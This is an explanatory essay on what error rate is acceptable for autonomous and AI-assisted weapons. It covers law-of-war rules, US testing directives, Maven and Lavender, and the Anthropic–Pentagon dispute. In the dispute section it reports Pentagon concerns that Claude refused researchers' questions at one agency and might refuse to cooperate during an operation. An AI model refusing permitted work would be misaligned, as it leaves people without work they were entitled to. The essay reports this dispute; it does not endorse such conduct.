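An army could correct much of the bias by logging every launch, including those where the weapon sent nothing back, and having people outside the unit and the company judge a random sample of the attacks. The army would still have trouble identifying a wrecked lorry behind enemy lines.

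## What rate of mistakes is acceptable

An army that knows how often its drone attacks grain lorries by mistake still has to decide what rate is acceptable. Officials rarely give a number. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said people must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Taken literally, that means no mistakes, a standard no weapon has ever met, with or without a human crew.

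### What the law of war demands

The main rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at fighters and military objects. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Precautions* include doing everything "feasible" to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

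None of these rules contains a percentage. Judging whether harm is "excessive" means comparing lives with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it said that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, and that the rule on doubt applies only if *substantial* doubt remains after an assessment. If the drone's score of 0.91 really meant a 9% chance that the vehicle was a grain lorry, the treaty doesn't specify whether that would be substantial doubt.

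The legality of an attack also depends on what the attackers knew or should have known beforehand. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, says commanders assess proportionality on the information they have before a strike, not on its results. A pilot who reasonably mistakes a lorry for a launcher has therefore not necessarily broken the law, even if the driver dies. An army that has measured a 2% error rate is in a stranger position, because it can reasonably believe that each target is a launcher while knowing that about 20 of its next 1,000 attacks will hit something else.

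An international court once came close to setting a numerical limit on acceptable error. In 2011, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because shells had landed in four towns more than 200 metres from any known military target. The trial judges treated that distance as the limit of honest error. In 2012, the appeals judges unanimously found that the trial judges had no sound basis for the 200-metre limit, and they overturned the convictions by three votes to two.

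A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is unlawful everywhere, so a high enough error rate must make a weapon illegal. No treaty sets that rate. Armies have to choose a standard themselves, and people have proposed at least five.

### A fixed ceiling

The simplest standard is one error limit for everybody, such as "no more than 1% of attacks may hit the wrong target". Testers can plan trials around it, and officials can set it before anyone is impatient to use the weapon. The American military has set such limits for older weapons.

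Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and one that fails to explode can kill a farmer years later. In 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered American forces to use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bombs unexploded after 2018. In November 2017, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan reversed the order and let commanders keep using the old stock until replacements arrived. In July 2023, the United States began sending Ukraine cluster shells that the Pentagon claimed had a failure rate of at most 2.35%.

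One common type of shell holds 88 submunitions. Even at the 1% limit, 10,000 such shells would leave about 8,800 unexploded submunitions in the ground, and at 2.35% they would leave about 20,700. The 1% limit would have ruled out most of the American stockpile, which is probably why it was abandoned.

Fuzes have a much stricter, long-standing limit. Under the American design standard, MIL-STD-1316, the chance that a fuze arms itself before anyone starts the launch must be no more than one in a million. Engineers rely on the fuze's design to meet this limit, rather than proving it by handling three million shells. They fit at least two independent locks that open in response to different forces, such as the shock of firing and the spin of the shell in flight. If each lock fails once in 1,000 times, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. This works because almost nothing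 that happens to a shell in a warehouse resembles being fired from a gun. Two classifiers applied to the same grain lorry are much less independent, so multiplying their error rates would understate the chance that both are wrong.

The Pentagon's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, uses a matrix that combines the severity of an accident with its probability over the life of the item. For accidents that could kill someone, its example figures work out like this:

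| Chance of the accident | Level of risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Less than 1 in a million | Medium |

A single-use drone that attacks a wrong vehicle 2% of the time falls in the top row. This doesn't ban the drone, but a more senior official has to accept the higher risk, much as the casualty cut-off value sends some strikes up the chain of command.

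The standard also warns that the probability of a software failure is difficult to determine and can't be based on historical data. For software, it uses the amount of control the software has instead of probability. Software that acts without anyone able to intervene falls in the strictest category, which requires developers to analyse the design and code and carry out in-depth safety tests. The standard therefore sets how thoroughly developers must check such software for faults, but it doesn't set a limit on how many failures are acceptable.

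A single error limit would also apply everywhere, though 1% may be needlessly strict over a closed stretch of sea and far too loose over a market. An army could set different limits for different conditions, but each would need its own trials. Supporters would also have to say whether the limit applies to each attack or to each vehicle examined.

### As good as a soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed comparing machines with people. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he argued that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is doubtful. It feels no anger or fear, and it may have better sensors. Arkin cited a 2006 Army survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that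 they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, for example by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting someone.

The argument is that if a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, refusing to use it means accepting avoidable deaths. Arkin didn't claim that existing robots were good enough, and he supported a moratorium until researchers could show that they were.

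Nobody knows the human error rate. The investigation in northern Iraq doesn't give it, because its figure for strikes that killed civilians combines strikes on misidentified targets with strikes on real targets that killed people nearby. Friendly fire caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, but that doesn't show how many engagements were mistakes.

The best-known direct comparison between human analysts and a machine involves Maven, the American targeting system in the Minab case. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The figures don't show how often either mistook a civilian vehicle for a tank, which matters more for civilians.

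Earlier figures for Maven are just as hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the first version identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials. A Lawfare review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven says that more than half of the system's early detections were wrong. Both figures could be true if real targets were rare in the footage. During one American raid, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. People and software make different mistakes, so a crew that uses both may do better than either alone, provided it checks the software's output.

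These numbers are for versions of Maven that the military has since replaced. Every American military command now uses the system, according to The Wire China, but no newer comparison with human analysts appears to be public. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, wrote that algorithms can beat people at recognizing objects in huge amounts of data, "but not necessarily in accuracy", and that they are reliable only in conditions that match their training.

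An army could measure the human error rate by showing crews and software the same recorded flights. To detect a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, it would need about 2,300 independent cases for each. But the crews would be in a quiet room, and half of Arkin's argument is about what fear and anger do to people in combat. They would probably make fewer mistakes in the test than in a war, which would make the software look worse next to the crews than it is.

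The standard also depends on which people the army compares the machine with. An exhausted crew sets a lower one than a rested crew consulting a lawyer. If the human process is bad, as it was in Minab, a machine could match it and still be unacceptable.

### Why a lower rate can mean more deaths

Suppose human crews make 1,000 attacks in a campaign and pick a wrong target in 5% of them, which is 50 mistakes. The army then buys drones that are wrong only 2% of the time. Because the drones are cheap and need no pilots, it makes 10,000 attacks, which leads to 200 mistakes. The number of mistakes quadruples even though the error rate falls by more than half. If each mistake harms three civilians, the number harmed rises from 150 to 600.

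Supporters of the drones can answer that crews would have made 500 mistakes in the same 10,000 attacks. That is a good answer if the army would have made those attacks anyway. If it attacks more because attacking has become easier, the fair comparison is between the 50 mistakes crews would have made in fewer attacks and the 200 the drones made.

There is some evidence that automation increases the number of targets. According to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also warns that the ability to cross-check those targets is eroding. The figures count targets processed, not strikes, but an army with five times as many candidates will probably carry out more strikes, and the additional targets may be less certain.

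An army could limit the total number of wrong attacks instead of the error rate. If it will accept 50 wrong attacks in a campaign, then at an error rate of 2% it can make 2,500 attacks before it has to stop attacking or improve the drone.

Machines running the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. They give the same score to the same image, and because they all learned from the same photographs, the same cases are missing from their training. People vary more. A gunner who grew up on a farm can recognise a grain lorry, while the gunner beside him may not.

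Suppose an army's drones make 100 attacks a day with an average error rate of 2%. If the mistakes are independent, ten or more attacks will be wrong on about one day in 29,000. Now suppose the drones make no mistakes on 49 days out of 50, but on the other day the light is unusual and every one of them attacks a lorry by mistake. The average is still two mistakes a day, but the army hits 100 wrong targets about once every seven weeks.

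Real cases are less extreme, because the drones see different vehicles from different angles. But Maven's algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, an article on Manson's book. Every copy of an algorithm will keep failing on wrecked tanks until engineers retrain it, whereas an analyst who has seen one wrecked tank will recognize the next.

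Human errors aren't independent either. The Patriot crews in Iraq had all learned to trust the same system. Shared software also has one advantage. A single update can fix a fault in every drone overnight, faster than an army can retrain 1,000 soldiers, although it can also introduce a new fault in every drone.

### Leaving it to the commander

Military lawyers might object that no general rate makes sense, because the law applies to each attack separately. If a launcher is about to fire at a city and would kill 40 people, a commander might reasonably send a drone with a 10% chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. The same drone would be a poor choice against an empty launcher parked for repairs.

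This standard fits the law best, and it uses what the commander knows about the place. But a commander can't decide simply by adding up lives. Suppose the drone has found a vehicle with only a 10% chance of being the launcher. Attacking it would save 0.1 × 40 = 4 people on average. If a wrong attack harms 3 civilians and a right one harms 0.1 on average, the expected harm is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.71 civilians. The attack would save more people than it harms on average, but the law forbids it because the vehicle is probably civilian and an attacker in doubt must treat the people in it as civilians.

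Commanders see only their own missions. If 200 of them each accept a 5% chance of a wrong attack, there will be about ten wrong attacks, a total nobody approved. A commander under pressure to produce results may also accept a higher chance of error than they did the week before. Israeli officers have described something like this in Gaza.

### Lavender

According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call, Israel's army used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The account relies on six unnamed intelligence officers, who said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on similarities to known militants in such things as phone use and contacts. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people.

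About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved the system for sweeping use. After that, officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence for junior targets. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

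If 10% of the 37,000 were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. If the sample was 300 people and 30 of them were wrongly marked, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people.

The figure also has more serious problems. The people who checked the sample could have been wrong. They checked affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser test than being a lawful target, and a source who worked with the training team said that the training data included civil defence workers. A sample drawn at one threshold also can't give the error rate at another, and the threshold changed. On days with too few targets, one officer said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", which would have brought in people whom the system rated as less likely to be militants.

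The 10% error rate is a share of the people marked, and it would be much smaller as a share of all civilians. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 false positives would be about 0.16% of the people who weren't militants. A system could therefore meet a limit of one error per 500 civilians and still wrongly mark thousands of them. The 10% also doesn't count family members killed in strikes on the people marked. Two of the officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

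The IDF rejects the account. It says it doesn't use AI to identify militants and that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected harm and military advantage. UPI (2024) found the distinction between a database and a target list unclear, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of members would effectively be a list of potential targets.

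The two accounts conflict less than they seem to about the check, because directives can require one that officers in a hurry don't make. They do conflict on whether the army authorized the shortcut, and no public document settles that question.

Lavender recommended targets and people approved the strikes, so it was not an autonomous weapon. It still shows how an army might come to accept an error rate. By the officers' account, the army measured Lavender's error rate without first asking what rate would be tolerable, found it good enough, and treated mistakes "statistically". One senior officer defended this in terms close to Arkin's, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

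An average is also a poor guide to the doubt in any one case. Suppose half of the people marked have a 1% chance of being civilians and the other half have a 19% chance. The average is 10%, but the law requires doubt to be assessed for each person, and an officer who sees only the average can't do that.

### The lowest practicable rate

British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a coal mine collapse, this has meant reducing a risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Britain's Ministry of Defence applies the same principle to its equipment. The law of war imposes a similar duty to take feasible precautions.

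Suppose that fitting the drone with a laser that measures a vehicle's length costs £500 and would cut wrong attacks from 2% to 1.5%. Fitting 1,000 drones would cost £500,000 and prevent about five wrong attacks, which is £100,000 per wrong attack prevented. An army that pays far more than that for a single missile could hardly call the laser impracticable. But if the army only had to meet a fixed ceiling of 2%, it would have no reason to fit the laser.

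The standard of the lowest practicable error rate tightens as technology improves, so a rate that was the best anyone could manage in 2024 may be negligent in 2027. But what is practicable depends on money, time and the state of the war, and the people who decide it usually want the weapon. The lowest practicable rate can also be terrible. If the best existing classifier is wrong in 30% of its attacks, the standard alone would still permit its use.

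British regulators solved that problem in civilian life by adding a limit. They treat a worker's risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable in almost all cases, whatever it would cost to reduce. An army could also combine a limit with a duty to go below it where it reasonably can. It would still have to choose the limit, and count missed targets too.

### No acceptable rate for people

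Some people think it is wrong to look for an acceptable error rate when the target is a human being. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups founded in 2012, wants a treaty against machines that target people. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and for limits on the rest.

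Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that it violates a person's dignity to be killed by the decision of a machine that can't understand what a life is worth. A soldier can at least recognize the target as a person and decide not to fire. Heyns's objection applies even when the machine makes no mistake, so a lower error rate doesn't answer it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that someone must be justly held responsible for deaths in war, and that nobody could be if a sufficiently autonomous weapon caused them. He reasoned that the programmer couldn't predict the attack, the commander didn't choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine.

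Critics reply that a shell or a mine doesn't recognize anyone's dignity either, and that being killed by an angry soldier is no more dignified. Defenders of the ban can accept part of this. But a gunner still decides to attack a particular place, and more than 160 states have banned anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, under a treaty that sets no acceptable rate of civilian victims. A state could hold the commander who launches an autonomous weapon responsible for whatever it does, though it may seem unfair to punish someone for an attack nobody could have foreseen.

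A ban on autonomous weapons is hardest to defend if the weapons would kill fewer civilians. If they halved the number of wrongful deaths, the people they would spare would have good reason to object to a ban. Some opponents of the weapons doubt that any will perform this well outside a test range. Others accept that a ban could mean more civilian deaths, just as many people would oppose executing suspects by algorithm even if the algorithm convicted fewer innocent people than juries do.

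The line between targeting people and targeting objects is also less clear than it looks. A ban on targeting people might allow the drone in the farmland example because it targets launchers, even though it could kill a launcher's crew or the driver of a lorry it attacks by mistake.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, publicly disputed how reliable autonomous weapons must be. The Pentagon already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work, and wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

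Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons can't exercise the judgment of trained troops. He added that they may one day prove critical to national defence. Deseret News (2026) quotes him as saying Anthropic is not "categorically against" them. His objection is therefore closer to Arkin's standard than to the campaigners'. He did not give an error rate for Claude or say what rate would change his mind.

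The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, but that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardize military operations and put troops at risk. Fortune (2026) suggested that the Pentagon and Anthropic might simply define "autonomous" differently.

On 3 March, the defense secretary formally moved to exclude Anthropic from the department's supply chain. A federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's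 refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the department had warned that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had written the law to address sabotage by foreign adversaries, not a company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. A district court in California had sided with Anthropic in a related case in August. In October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

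Anthropic feared that an autonomous weapon would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared that it would fail to attack when needed. A test could measure both kinds of mistake. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to prototype such weapons with the department in a "sandbox", a closed test environment, but that the department wasn't interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start. The department may see it differently. The appeals court only had to decide whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, so it didn't need to know how often Claude would choose a wrong target.

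### What waiting costs

The argument for moving faster is that people also die while testing continues. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. If the drone makes fewer mistakes than the crews it would replace, every month of delay means more mistaken attacks. Soldiers may also die because the army had no drone to send in their place.

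Whether this justifies skipping tests depends on how sure the army is that the drone is better. Suppose it makes 100 attacks a month, and human crews choose a wrong target in 5% of them. Engineers think there is a 70% chance that the drone's rate is 2% and a 30% chance that it is 8%. Three months of testing would settle which. Over two years, the army could expect these totals:

| Policy | Wrong attacks |
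|---|---|
| Keep the human crews | 120 |
| Field the drone now and keep it regardless | 91 |
| Test for three months, then choose | 76 |
| Field the drone now, and withdraw it after three months if it is bad | 72 |

Fielding the drone at once is better than never fielding it, and testing it first is better still. Fielding it at once and monitoring it closely gives the best result, and is roughly what Ukraine does with new weapons. But this only works if the army recognizes wrong attacks when they happen. In the American audit of ten AI projects, three officials said they didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reports. If nobody monitors the drone, the army gets the result in the second row of the table while believing it chose the fourth.

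The table counts only wrong attacks. If the drone would also save many soldiers, each month of testing does more harm than the table shows. On the table's figures, testing first is better than fielding the drone untested if the testing takes less than about ten months. Testing can overrun, however, and the F-35's simulated trials finished three years late.

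## The rules for fielding, and who decides the evidence is enough

Suppose the army wants to field the farmland drone based on 40 clean live shots, 100,000 simulated attacks and a list of operating limits. In the United States, three senior officials would have to decide whether that is enough: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary for research would also have faced an earlier decision, before formal development began.

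Both reviews are part of Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons.

### What the officials have to check

The Department of Defense gives the officials a list of things to verify at each review. These are the main ones:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed reliability under those conditions |
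| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Training, controls and doctrine demonstrably allow it |
| Risk of wrong attacks | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Somebody is watching for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who takes "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The test plans have to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". **The directive contains no error rate, no confidence level and no minimum number of trials.**

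Leaving the numbers out is reasonable because no single limit would suit every place, and tying the standard to the consequences lets officials demand more evidence where a mistake would kill more people. But without numbers, officials have little guidance. After forty shots with no wrong target, testers can say with 95% confidence that the drone's wrong-target rate is below 7.2%. Two officials might disagree about whether that is acceptable over empty desert, and both could claim to be following the policy.

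The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous weapons. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, expected this work to help settle how safe a weapon has to be. No such thresholds appear to be public.

Outsiders can't work out the standard from past decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

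### Weapons that skip the senior review

Many autonomous weapons do not need review by the three officials. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt.

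The exempt defensive weapons may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. But Scharre includes aircraft and vehicles among the permitted targets, and these can have people inside.

The harbour drone in the earlier example would probably be exempt because it defends a naval base and a supervisor monitors it. But its defensive role also means that it would operate on the night of an attack, when it endangers civilian boats most.

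Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, is one such weapon. Defenders of the exemption can point out that these weapons have served for decades and that a crew under missile attack has only seconds to act. That is a strong argument for letting the machine fire quickly, but a weaker one for skipping a review that would take place long before any attack.

An exempt weapon still needs realistic testing and a legal review. Since 2023, its developers have also had to document why it is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this as a box to tick in the buying process, so that no weapon is treated as exempt because nobody checked.

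### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities at the time, called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. He added that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Much of the revision does just clarify who does what, but comparing it with the Department of Defense's 2012 text shows several changes of substance:

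| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Testing and training "will ensure" that the weapon works as expected | They "will provide sufficient confidence" |
| Exempt defensive weapons | They protect crewed bases and vehicles | They may also protect uncrewed vehicles, and may operate at a distance from the people they protect |
| Bystanders | No specific check | Officials check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets |
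| After fielding | Teams retest the weapon when it changes | They also watch for changes in its surroundings, data and use |
| Waivers | The approving officials ask together, and can't skip the legal review | Any one of them can ask, and the exception for the legal review is gone |

The weaker standard of proof may be more honest, because no finite number of trials can "ensure" that a weapon works, as the arithmetic of 299 clean attacks shows. Officials who approved weapons under the old wording were promising more than testing could prove.

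The deputy defense secretary can now waive the lawyers' part of the senior review too. This change may matter less in practice than it appears to, because a separate part of the directive, which the waiver doesn't mention, requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

In 2012, the department also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be unable to choose new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 text dropped that requirement with little attention, and the department now considers what the designers intended instead. A drone designed to start selecting targets when its radio link fails would presumably count as having an autonomous mode, and would therefore need the senior review unless it was exempt.

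### The overdue update

In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered it to review the policy every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have a version it hasn't released.

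The memorandum gives some idea of what a new text might contain. AI for national security must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test it for security and reliability. Their contracts must also stop suppliers from disabling a system or materially modifying it. This contract requirement relates to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but it could also help testers, because it would keep suppliers from making test results obsolete by changing the software without the testers' knowledge.

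Mondaq suggests that the update could radically change American policy on AI in warfare. But AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) notes that the same memorandum acknowledges the need for oversight of autonomous weapons.

### A test manual for one kind of AI

The directive requires the armed services to test autonomous weapons rigorously but doesn't specify how. In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued Manual 5000.101, which provides some of the missing guidance for operational tests, including the rule that testers must keep some data hidden from developers.

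The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. The drone's classifier learned this way from photographs labelled "launcher" or "lorry". The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", and the department plans to extend it when test procedures for them mature.

Those exclusions cover a good deal of current military software. Developers used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to train at least one of the dogfighting programs in DARPA's trials. Generative AI includes the large language models that the Pentagon uses for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

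The department's argument about maturity has some merit. To test a classifier, a team can collect 3,000 photographs, agree on the right label for each and count the mistakes. Testers can't prepare a list of right answers for a program that flies an aircraft, because every turn it makes changes what it sees next, so they have to judge whole flights. Before testing a language model that drafts strike plans, they have to agree on what makes a plan bad, since hundreds of different plans might be acceptable.

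The directive still applies to such weapons, so they must be tested, but because of the exclusion each test team has to invent its own method. Two teams may then measure different things, and the officials who read both reports will struggle to compare them.

The manual can also cover one part of a weapon and not another. If engineers used reinforcement learning to teach the farmland drone how to search its square, the manual would cover the classifier but not the program that chooses the drone's path. Yet the path determines the angle from which the camera views each lorry, and a change of angle was enough to make the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program fail. The department requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the weapon, which might reveal such a failure, but it gives them no procedure for testing the path program, the part most likely to cause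 one.

Even for classifiers, the manual sets no pass mark. Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but each programme's requirements determine what score is good enough. The department suggests that testers judge whether the test data are adequate by measuring how much they differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the weapon will be used.

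### Why lawyers need test results

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews of new weapons under its own rules.

For most weapons, lawyers need fairly simple test data. They may want to know how far a shell typically lands from its aim point, to judge whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. A person then chooses the target, and the law governs that choice separately.

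An autonomous weapon makes part of the choice itself, so the lawyers have to consider how well its software tells lorries from launchers. A developer's claim of 98% accuracy won't help them much, as the farmland example showed. They need to know the false-positive rate, the mix of vehicles where the army will use the drone, and whether the tests covered the light and weather there.

They can use that information to attach conditions. They might conclude that the drone is lawful over farmland by day, but that nobody has shown it can distinguish targets at dusk. Without it, they can do little more than check that the weapon could be used lawfully somewhere, which is true of almost any weapon.

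Timing makes this harder because the Pentagon's preliminary review takes place before formal development, when the lawyers can read a test plan but no results for the finished weapon. By the time the results arrive, the army may have spent years and a lot of money on the drone, and a lawyer who objects will be unpopular. The Pentagon also requires legal reviews of modifications, but if developers retrain the classifier every month, someone has to decide which versions differ enough to need another review.

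The protocol doesn't prescribe a method for these reviews or require states to publish them. Only a minority of states are known to carry them out systematically. The reviewers usually work for the government that wants the weapon, and they rely on its testers for their facts.

### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules for military AI, including weapons, in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones to more senior people.

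The British approach therefore starts from a project's risk, whereas the American senior review starts from whether a machine selects the target. A tool like Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve, could get closer scrutiny in Britain than under the American directive. Britain also says that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, and that people must have "context-appropriate" involvement in weapons that select and attack targets. That phrase, like "sufficient confidence", leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it.

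NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Under its reliability principle, which closely resembles the Pentagon's, AI should have well-defined uses, and members should test it for those uses throughout its life. In 2024 NATO added the goal of an alliance-wide network for testing AI. The network could let a small member use test ranges and expertise it can't afford alone, but each member still decides for itself whether to field a weapon.

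At the United Nations, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. One is that risk assessment should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying them. The principles aren't binding and don't specify how much testing is enough. A group of government experts had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out something more detailed. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a common testing standard.

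Neither Russia nor China appears to have published test rules as detailed as the American ones.

### The Pentagon's independent testers

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, in 1983 because many members distrusted the armed services' reports on their own weapons. The Sergeant York, an early case, seemed to justify their distrust. It was a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun meant to pick out and track aircraft largely by itself. In 1985, after operational tests, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it because the improvements it offered weren't worth the further cost. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

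The office's director works for the defense secretary but also reports to Congress. By law, a major weapons programme can't go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported on its operational tests. This rule doesn't always keep untested weapons out of service. Manufacturers had built more than 600 F-35s for the American services by the time that aircraft's trials ended.

The office has limited power over autonomous weapons. Its director isn't one of the three officials who approve them, although the office has a seat on the working group that advises those officials. The office approves test plans only for major programmes and others it chooses to oversee. A drone that costs a few thousand dollars may fall into neither group, even if the army buys 10,000 of them. The service that owns the drone must still test it, but may be the only judge of the results.

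In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. In July 2026, the office restricted access to its past reports.

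Although the smaller staff and the restricted reports are facts, Reed's warning is still a prediction. It is plausible, because half as many people can't examine the same number of test plans as closely. But there appears to be no public evidence that the cuts let a particular autonomous weapon reach troops with a fault the office would have found. Such evidence will also be harder to find if the office publishes less.

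Congress also has its own auditors, who did the survey of ten AI projects. They can embarrass the Pentagon but can't stop it from fielding a weapon.

### Reusing old evidence against drones

The Pentagon has sped up approvals most for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. In a counter-drone memo issued in autumn 2026, Hegseth told officials to use earlier approvals and test data when they make "comparable" decisions, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). Officials may give temporary or conditional approval if tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

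Much of this is sensible, because if one service has run 299 clean trials of a weapon, another learns little by repeating them under the same conditions. The danger is that officials may accept different conditions as comparable. Suppose a weapon wrongly engages one in 1,000 of the harmless aircraft and hobby drones that it detects. At a remote desert base where it detects ten a month, this would happen about once in eight years. Near a city, where it detects 2,000 a month, it would happen about twice a month. The false-positive rate from the old tests would still be right, but wrongful engagements would be 200 times as frequent.

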